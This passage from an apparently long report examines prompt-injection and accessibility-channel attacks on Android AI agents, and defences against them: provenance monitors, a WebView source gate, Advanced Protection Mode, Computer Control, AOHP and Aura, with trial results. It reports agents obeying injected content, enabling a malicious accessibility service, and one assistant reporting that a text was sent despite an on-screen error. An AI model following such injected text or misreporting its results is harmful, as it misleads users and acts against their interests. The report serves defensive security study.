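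Most of these measurements came from a modified version of Android, but the researchers got the same result on an unmodified Android 16 system with an older WebView. Their tools shortened long values, didn't unpack nested ones, and may have missed some elements. The results therefore don't rule out other ways of finding the origin, or different behaviour in other versions. The researchers told the vendor about a concern with how AppFunctions attributes calls, and the vendor asked them to file the WebView finding separately. The vendor has not confirmed either as a vulnerability.

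### Blocking calls after the agent reads an untrusted app

Ahn and Lee built two prototypes that use source information to decide whether to allow a call. Both send messages through AppFunctions to ChatApp, an experimental app that only stores them in memory.

Their application-source monitor tracks which apps an agent has recently read. They changed Android to record which app each piece of accessibility content came from. If the agent has read an untrusted app in the past 60 seconds, the monitor blocks calls that change something, such as sending a message, unless the user has confirmed them. It doesn't restrict calls that only read data.

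The table shows how many messages ChatApp stored in tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Protection | Attacker's messages stored | Legitimate messages stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10/10 | 9/9 |
| Label warning the model about untrusted content | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Confirmation required for every message | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Monitor, with sources supplied by the test software | 0/10 | 10/10 |
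| Monitor, with sources from Android's own log | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The warning label appears effective here only because the model never chose the attacker's action in those ten trials. When the researchers reworded the attack in four ways, the attacker's message got through in 28 of 40 trials. The monitor, by contrast, stopped calls the model had already decided to make, and it ignored a sentence in the content claiming that the user had authorised the action.

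The fourth row makes the monitor look more selective than it is. The test software marked the legitimate messages as confirmed by the user, but it didn't pass that confirmation to the system in the third row. With the same confirmation, that system would have stored those messages too.

The last row is the most realistic. The legitimate messages in those trials came after the agent had read untrusted content, and none had a confirmation. The monitor blocked all of them and every attack, so it did no better than a monitor that refused everything. The result was the same with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model, where it blocked all 9 recorded attacks and all 10 legitimate messages.

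In smaller tests, it let messages through in all three tasks where the agent had read only a trusted app. It blocked all three legitimate tasks that used content from another app, and one unrelated task that came too soon afterwards. Someone who had just used an agent to read a restaurant's page might therefore have to confirm a message they had dictated word for word.

The monitor essentially prompts the user to confirm an action unless the agent has recently read only trusted apps. This could be useful for rare, high-stakes actions, but people who had to confirm most messages might stop reading the prompts. The monitor also wouldn't stop the false venue if the organiser's page appeared in a trusted app, because it doesn't distinguish the app's own content from an advertisement inside the app.

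In the tests with supplied sources, the monitor got its list of sources from an attribution record attached to the call. Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.ExecuteAppFunctionRequest* (2026) lists a method for reading such a record, added in API level 37. But Ahn and Lee warn that a caller could change what it puts in the record. Android's own log is more trustworthy because the agent doesn't write it.

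### Tying a call to one paragraph

Ahn and Lee's other prototype, the WebView source-reference gate, checks the particular text that the agent wants to send. It works as follows:

1. A modified browser labels each element on a web page with an identifier, its document, its origin and a digital fingerprint of its text.
2. When the user selects a paragraph, Android stores a copy with these labels and gives the agent a reference to it.
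3. The user approves sending that paragraph to a particular recipient once.
4. When the agent makes the call, Android checks that the reference matches the approved paragraph and that its origin is on the approved list. The messaging app then sends the stored copy, whatever text the model supplied.

The researchers tested the gate with two identical paragraphs, one from an approved origin and one from an unapproved origin, so comparing the text can't distinguish them. ChatApp stored both paragraphs with the origin check off, but only the approved one with it on. The gate also rejected a call that used the unapproved paragraph's reference after the user had approved the other paragraph. In a related comparison, a policy that trusted the host app accepted text from both origins, while a policy that rejected all web content refused both.

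The stored copy also closes a TOCTOU gap. When the researchers changed the paragraph on the page after it was selected, ChatApp still received the original wording. A separate mode, meant to cancel the call if the paragraph changed, did not detect the edit.

They ran each of these conditions once, which shows that the checks work as designed in those cases but not how reliably they would work across many apps and websites.

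### What the 24 live trials tested

In another test, Qwen2.5-7B could choose between an approved paragraph and an unapproved one that contained an injected instruction. The test used four styles of attack, including false urgency and an appeal to authority, six times each. The model never chose the unapproved paragraph in the 24 trials.

The gate therefore had nothing to block in the trials, and the evidence that it can stop a bad call comes from the direct tests, in which the researchers submitted the unapproved paragraph themselves. The trials aren't strong evidence about the model either, because its prompt included labels identifying the approved paragraph, and an agent reading WebView through accessibility would not have those labels. In the monitor tests without such labels, the same model chose the attacker's target 10 times out of 10.

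Stronger models may rarely need such a gate. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two Gemini models never chose the attacker's target in 256 trials combined. Each model had only 49 to 59 trials, so any of them could still have a true rate of 5 percent. Phi-3-mini chose the target in 19 of 20 trials, but the researchers used different tests for the small and large models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some small models also scored zero only because they failed to produce a usable plan.

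The gate is not yet complete enough to rely on. Test software simulated the user's selection and approval. Android had no secure way to confirm that the origin labels came from a real browser, so a malicious app could have forged them. The browser didn't capture a paragraph and its origin in a single step, so the page could change in between. The researchers also used a basic version of Chromium instead of WebView inside an ordinary app, and assumed that the two would behave alike.

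The gate works only on exact text, which may be its hardest limit to remove. People often want an agent to summarise a page or combine details from several emails. A summary has no single origin, so one source's label wouldn't show where each statement came from. Ahn and Lee suggest treating such text as having an unknown source, and either blocking it or asking the user again. Asking again would bring back many of the prompts the gate could otherwise avoid.

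### Giving the model less to call

Developers can limit the damage from a misled agent without knowing where the text it read came from. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* covers apps that let a language model use tools. "Excessive agency" means the model has more power to act than its job requires, which an attacker can exploit through prompt injection.

Google recommends giving a model only the functions it needs and making each one do a single thing. A function that reads one type of setting is safer than one that runs any shell command. The app should hold as few Android permissions as possible, and the model should act with the user's own permissions, not an administrator's.

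O'Reilly's bike-sharing agent has such a small set. Its three functions only look up networks and stations, so a misled model could send someone to the wrong station but couldn't use them to message a stranger. The developers of a messaging app have a harder choice. They could offer a function that prepares a draft and leave the user to press Send, which would be safer but much less convenient.

Google tells developers to require the user's approval in the app for risky actions, including purchases, deletions and messages. This works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. An agent that also has accessibility access might be able to press the approval button. Confirmation dialogs also didn't reliably stop the action rebinding attacks.

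Google also advises developers to check the details a model supplies and to have their servers verify each request independently. These checks can catch a malformed address or a payment above the user's limit. They wouldn't catch the false venue, because it appears in an ordinary sentence addressed to one of the user's own contacts. The user would be more likely to notice it if a confirmation dialog showed where the sentence came from, but the messaging app can't show this because Android doesn't pass on the origin.

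## Restricting accessibility services and building agent support into Android

App developers can't add information that Android doesn't give them or stop another app's accessibility service from reading the screen. Those changes have to be made in Android itself. Google has restricted accessibility services and allows only preloaded assistants to use a safer way of operating apps. Two research teams propose redesigning the operating system around agents.

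### The restriction in Android 17

Advanced Protection Mode is an optional setting that turns on many of Android's strictest defences at once. Google introduced it in Android 16 for people at high risk of attack. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) compares it to Apple's Lockdown Mode. Among other things, it blocks apps from unknown sources and restricts data over USB.

Android 17 added a limit to Advanced Protection Mode that lets only apps labelled as accessibility tools use accessibility services. In a test build described in Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps*, Android greyed out other apps in the accessibility settings, so the user couldn't turn them on, and withdrew any access the user had already granted.

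*Android 17 is here* (McCullough, 2026) announced the finished version for most supported Pixel phones on 16 June 2026. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* lists the restriction among Android 17's features. An earlier article on that site, *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse*, calls the version "Android 17.2", probably a mistake for the second beta of Android 17. The restriction doesn't affect people who leave the mode off. Phones with Android 14 or 15, such as those Zhang and colleagues tested, don't have the mode.

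Developers set the label in their own app's files, so a malicious app could claim it falsely. Google Play asks developers who use the label which disabilities their app serves and requests a video of the app working. The mode blocks apps from unknown sources, which should keep out new apps that avoid this review. But a falsely labelled app might keep its access if the user sideloaded it before turning the mode on.

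### Google Play's ban on autonomous apps

Google Play's rules apply whether or not the mode is on. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which is almost exactly what a mobile agent does. An app may still follow a fixed rule written by a person, such as silencing the phone whenever the calendar shows a meeting. Its developers have to explain what data it collects and get the user's consent and Google's approval.

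Google's *Preview*, a page about upcoming policy changes, describes this wording as a clarification of existing rules that takes effect on 28 January 2026. It gives three reasons for the ban: autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge.

In 2017 Google planned to remove apps that used accessibility services from its store after 30 days unless their developers could show that this use helped disabled users. It paused the plan after hearing about other legitimate uses, according to *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps* (Ramel, 2017). XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* describes a later attempt, by which time Google recommended alternatives for many of the features involved. Agents are harder to accommodate this way because independent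 developers have no approved alternative for operating other people's apps.

### Who loses access

The store policy and the mode treat some apps differently:

| App | Google Play's policy | With Advanced Protection Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious listener without the label | Prohibited, if Google detects it | Loses access |
| General-purpose agent such as AutoGLM | Prohibited from using accessibility to act autonomously | Loses access |
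| Automation tool with fixed rules | Allowed with disclosure, consent and approval | Loses access |
| Password manager | Allowed with disclosure, consent and approval | Loses access |
| Screen reader | Allowed | Keeps access |
| Agent designed mainly for disabled people | Allowed if Google verifies it as an accessibility tool | Keeps access |

The mode is much more effective than the policy against a malicious app that listens to accessibility events. It should stop an unlabelled app from using those events to record an agent's text or time a fake login screen. In the action rebinding tests, agents themselves turned on a malicious app's accessibility service. The mode should prevent this too, because an agent can't press a switch that Android has disabled. However, the user must have already turned on the mode.

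Google is also adding a less drastic defence to Android 17 in the second half of 2026, according to Help Net Security. It will monitor in real time for known signs of malware, including abuse of accessibility permissions. This could help people who leave the mode off, but a listener that only reads text may look much like an ordinary service.

An agent that depends on accessibility can't work in the mode, and its developers can't offer it on Google Play in that form. They could distribute it from a website or build a PC framework that uses ADB instead, but neither is clearly safer for the user. Distributing it from a website gets people used to installing apps from outside the store, and using ADB brings back that channel's weaknesses. The mode may also obstruct PC frameworks, since it restricts USB data and Open-AutoGLM needs a sideloaded keyboard.

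Automation tools lose access even though the store allows them. heise online warns in *Android 17* that some launchers, automation tools and customisation apps could become useless in the mode. Android Authority considers this a fair trade for people who need the protection. That seems right while the mode is optional, but the restriction would be much harder to justify if Google applied it to everyone.

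Disabled users keep their screen readers and other verified tools. Google lets such tools act autonomously if this serves their main purpose. But the exemption depends on the app rather than the user. Google says a general voice assistant doesn't qualify just because it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. Someone with a tremor who relies on such an assistant to operate other apps would therefore have to find a specialised tool, or leave the mode off and lose its other protections.

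### The security case and the competition objection

The case for restricting accessibility services rests on existing malware. Danny Bradbury, quoted by Help Net Security, points to DroidLock, which uses accessibility services to steal personal data before demanding a ransom, and Albiriox, which uses them to give attackers remote control of a phone. Other protections also depend on restricting these services. For example, Android 17 withholds text messages containing login codes from most apps for three hours, but an accessibility service could read the code as soon as the messaging app displayed it.

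A malicious listener and a legitimate agent also request the same access in the same settings menu, where users have little chance of telling them apart.

The objection concerns Google's alternative. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a virtual-display framework of the same name that only assistants preloaded by phone makers can use. An assistant can request up to six apps for a session, and Android asks the user before the assistant operates an app for the first time. Only one session can run at a time. 9to5Google found that an early version of the settings page listed the Google app, which runs Gemini, as the only eligible app.

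International Business Times' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Assistants Same New Android Access* describes the resulting gap between Gemini, which can carry out a task across several apps, and rival assistants, which have largely had to stay inside their own. The European Commission raised this problem under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Its complaint concerned Android's privileged features, not the accessibility rules. But accessibility services were the main way for a downloaded agent to do similar work without a phone maker's approval, so restricting them strengthens the complaint.

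Google rejects the criticism. When the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, Google's senior competition counsel, Clare Kelly, said that Android was "open by design". According to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026), Google also argues that giving outside apps deep system permissions bypasses important safeguards.

Security is a better reason to restrict accessibility services than to reserve Computer Control for preloaded assistants. Google's reasons for the store policy apply to any autonomous agent, including Gemini. Computer Control addresses those concerns with a permission prompt, a limited list of apps and a way for the user to take over. The same controls would apply to a rival that used the framework, though Google or someone else would still have to check that the rival was trustworthy.

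### The European order

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that Google must do this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest.

Google may require certification for five of the features, including Computer Control and AppFunctions. Independent bodies will certify assistants for free, and Google must accept their decisions. Google can't revoke an assistant's certification, but it approves the certifying bodies and can remove one. A certified assistant could draft emails in Gmail, read and send text messages, and place calls. This gives downloaded agents a lawful alternative to accessibility services, at least in Europe, but its safety will depend heavily on how strict the certifiers are.

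The other six features need no certification. With the user's consent, one of them gives apps continuous background access to the microphone, camera, location and screen contents. Google can require encryption and process isolation, but it can't choose which apps may ask for this access. If Google builds the feature as The Hacker News describes it, an uncertified app might be able to read what an agent types without using accessibility. Advanced Protection Mode would then need to restrict this feature too to remain effective.

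Google's warning that the order could "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails" (MacRumors, *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*, 2026) is therefore more convincing for screen access than for Computer Control. As a remedy, the order lets Google ask the Commission to move a feature onto the certified list if Google shows good cause.

The companies whose apps an agent operates have much less say in these changes. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers control AppFunctions, but that the preloaded assistant controls Computer Control. Computer Control requires no changes to the app, and the user's consent is enough. The dispute over the Doubao phone showed that large app companies may not accept this arrangement. The European order settles only which assistants Google must admit.

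### AOHP: hiding private values from the agent

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes the Android Open Harness Project, an open-source version of Android that treats an agent as a participant in the system, with its own interfaces and rules. It remains compatible with existing apps. An agent can use an app's programming interface, a command line or a structured description of the screen, and falls back on the ordinary display when it has to. It can also work on virtual displays while the user does something else, and receive notifications that might disappear before it next checks the screen.

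The main security feature keeps private data away from the model. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay for a taxi:

1. AOHP finds the card number and puts it in a protected store, or vault. The agent sees only a placeholder identifying it as a payment card.
2. The agent asks a trusted part of the system to use that placeholder in the taxi app.
3. The system checks the purpose and destination against its policy, and asks the user if necessary.
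4. If the request passes, the system enters the number in the app itself, without showing it to the agent.

AOHP also uses taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and keeps the label attached when software copies or changes the data. For instance, if the agent combined the user's home address with other text, the result would still carry the label. The system checks for labels before data leaves the phone or appears somewhere new.

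Zhao and colleagues compared AOHP with ordinary Android on 30 tasks in real apps, using the OpenClaw agent on both:

| Measure | Ordinary Android | AOHP |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion, with credit for partial success | 54.44% | 75.56% |
| Tasks fully completed | 13 | 20 |
| Total time on the 11 tasks both completed | 33.94 minutes | 18.93 minutes |
| Tokens (units of text the model processed) on those 11 tasks | 7.10 million | 3.44 million |

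The savings in time and tokens look substantial. The difference in task completion is less certain, because the figures imply that AOHP completed nine tasks that ordinary Android didn't, while ordinary Android completed two that AOHP didn't. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6.5 percent of the time. The researchers also wrote the tasks around the abilities AOHP was meant to improve, including a whole category that involved reacting to events such as an incoming message.

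None of these tasks tested security, so the researchers built a payment app and marked its sensitive fields. AOHP passed all five checks. It hid account details from the agent, allowed harmless actions, asked before payments, refused requests outside its policy, and removed private data from transaction notifications.

The checks show that the parts work together when a developer has labelled the data correctly, but not how well AOHP finds sensitive data in an unlabelled app, where it has to use detection rules. The study also didn't include a hostile app, so it has no measured results for any of the attacks on agents' channels.

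AOHP would probably do little to stop a malicious accessibility service. When the system enters a card number in the taxi app, it hides the number from the agent, but the app may still display the number or produce a text-change event. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a restriction on which other services can receive the number.

### Aura: separating the planner from the apps

Aura makes a more radical change by removing the screen from the agent's work. Zou and colleagues, who studied the Doubao phone, propose dividing the agent into several parts:

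- A *system agent* interprets the user's request and plans the steps, but can't operate other companies' apps directly.
- Each participating app has an *app agent*, which runs in its own sandbox and receives only the details needed for its step.
- An *Agent Kernel*, a protected part of the operating system, checks every message between them.

The kernel relies on a signed identity card for each agent. In the paper's notation, the card is

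*C* = Sign(*D* ‖ *K* ‖ *S*<sub>max</sub>),

where ‖ means that the items are joined together. *D* identifies the developer, app and user, *K* is a public key that lets others verify the agent, and *S*<sub>max</sub> lists the most it may ever do. A central registry signs the card. If an agent asks for a set of permissions *P*, the kernel first checks that *P* ⊆ *S*<sub>max</sub>, meaning that everything in *P* is on the list. It would refuse a wallpaper app's request to send messages without even asking the user, if the app's card didn't cover messaging.

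If a sensitive action passes this test, the user may also have to grant the permission, and a language model checks whether the action fits the original request. The kernel blocks connections to internet domains the app didn't declare in advance.

Aura also uses taint tracking, but it labels data that may be untrustworthy rather than data that is private, as AOHP does. This includes all data from web pages, other apps and the clipboard. If a sensitive action would use a detail from labelled data, the kernel stops and asks the user to confirm. In the example of the false meeting venue, both the advertisement's text and the organiser's would carry the label, so the user would still have to spot the mistake in the confirmation box.

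### A simulated phone against a real one

Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, an existing set of phone tasks, and compared it with two modes of the Doubao assistant:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time | Risky tasks where the agent did something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard | 26 of 35 | About 441 s | 19 of 45 |
| Doubao, pro | 27 of 35 | About 513 s | 18 of 45 |
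| Aura | 33 of 35 | About 69 s | 2 of 45 |

Doubao had to navigate real apps, while Aura ran on a simulated phone whose apps offered mock interfaces designed for it. Aura also used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. Some of Aura's advantage in speed and reliability must come from not having to read screens, as its design intends, but the experiment can't separate this from the effects of the other differences.

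One of Doubao's failures shows how structured replies can help. The assistant tried to send a text message from a phone without a SIM card and reported success, even though the screen showed an error. An app agent would return a failure code, which is much harder to misread. Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks had other causes. In one, the system agent repeated the same call until it ran out of time, and in the other, the checking model rejected a harmless action.

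The security result is only partly about hostile apps. Ten of the 45 risky tasks contained indirect prompt injections, and Doubao resisted all ten in both modes. All its failures came from the other 35, which covered areas such as offensive content, biased decisions and private information. Doubao failed 51 to 54 percent of those 35 tasks, which may explain the paper's inconsistent overall figures.

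In one such task, a memo contained a passcode and an instruction not to include it in a message. Doubao forwarded the passcode anyway, but Aura's checking model blocked the message. This is evidence that a second check can catch an agent's mistake. Zou and colleagues didn't measure how Aura responds to fake apps, overlays or a malicious accessibility service, so the claim that it protects against them rests only on its design.

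### Channels closed and changes required

The table compares the measures by how they are meant to work. Of these, only Advanced Protection Mode includes a restriction that Google has already released to the public and that applies to other apps on the phone.

| Measure | Channels it would close | What it leaves open | What app makers must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Protection Mode | Accessibility services, to apps without the label | Stored screenshots, broadcasts, redirected taps and forged deep links | Accessibility tools need the label; other apps need a different interface |
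| Google Play's policy | None technically; it keeps agents that use accessibility out of the store | Every channel, for agents from elsewhere | Agent developers must stop using accessibility to act autonomously |
| Computer Control | ADB, stored screenshots and keyboard broadcasts, for assistants that use it | Misleading content on the screen | Nothing |
| AOHP | ADB from a PC, stored screenshots and keyboard broadcasts, if agents use its own interfaces | Misleading content, accessibility listeners, and redirected taps when the agent uses the display | Nothing for basic use; labels and descriptions for fuller protection |
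| Aura | Screenshots, simulated taps and typing, and unverified links between apps | False content from a genuine app, and mistakes inside an app agent | Build and register an app agent, declare its limits and check its content |

None of these measures removes misleading text, because an agent has to read messages and web pages to be useful. Even with Advanced Protection Mode on, an app can still put false descriptions of its own screen in the accessibility tree, and an agent that reads the layout over ADB will receive them.

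AOHP and Aura take opposite approaches to apps whose developers add no agent support. AOHP can still operate most of them through the display, so it would be useful immediately, but the agent then faces many of the old attacks. Zhao and colleagues also expect trouble with apps that try to block automation. Aura's system agent can't operate an app directly, so an app without its own agent would be unavailable to it.

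Aura therefore depends on companies such as Tencent choosing to take part. Unlike the Doubao phone, Aura would let WeChat verify which agent was calling and decide what to let it do. In return, Tencent would have to write an app agent, route its sensitive actions through the kernel, and make it refuse harmful requests that the kernel can't detect from outside the app's sandbox. Tencent would also have to accept that a registry run by phone makers and operating-system companies could revoke its agent's identity.
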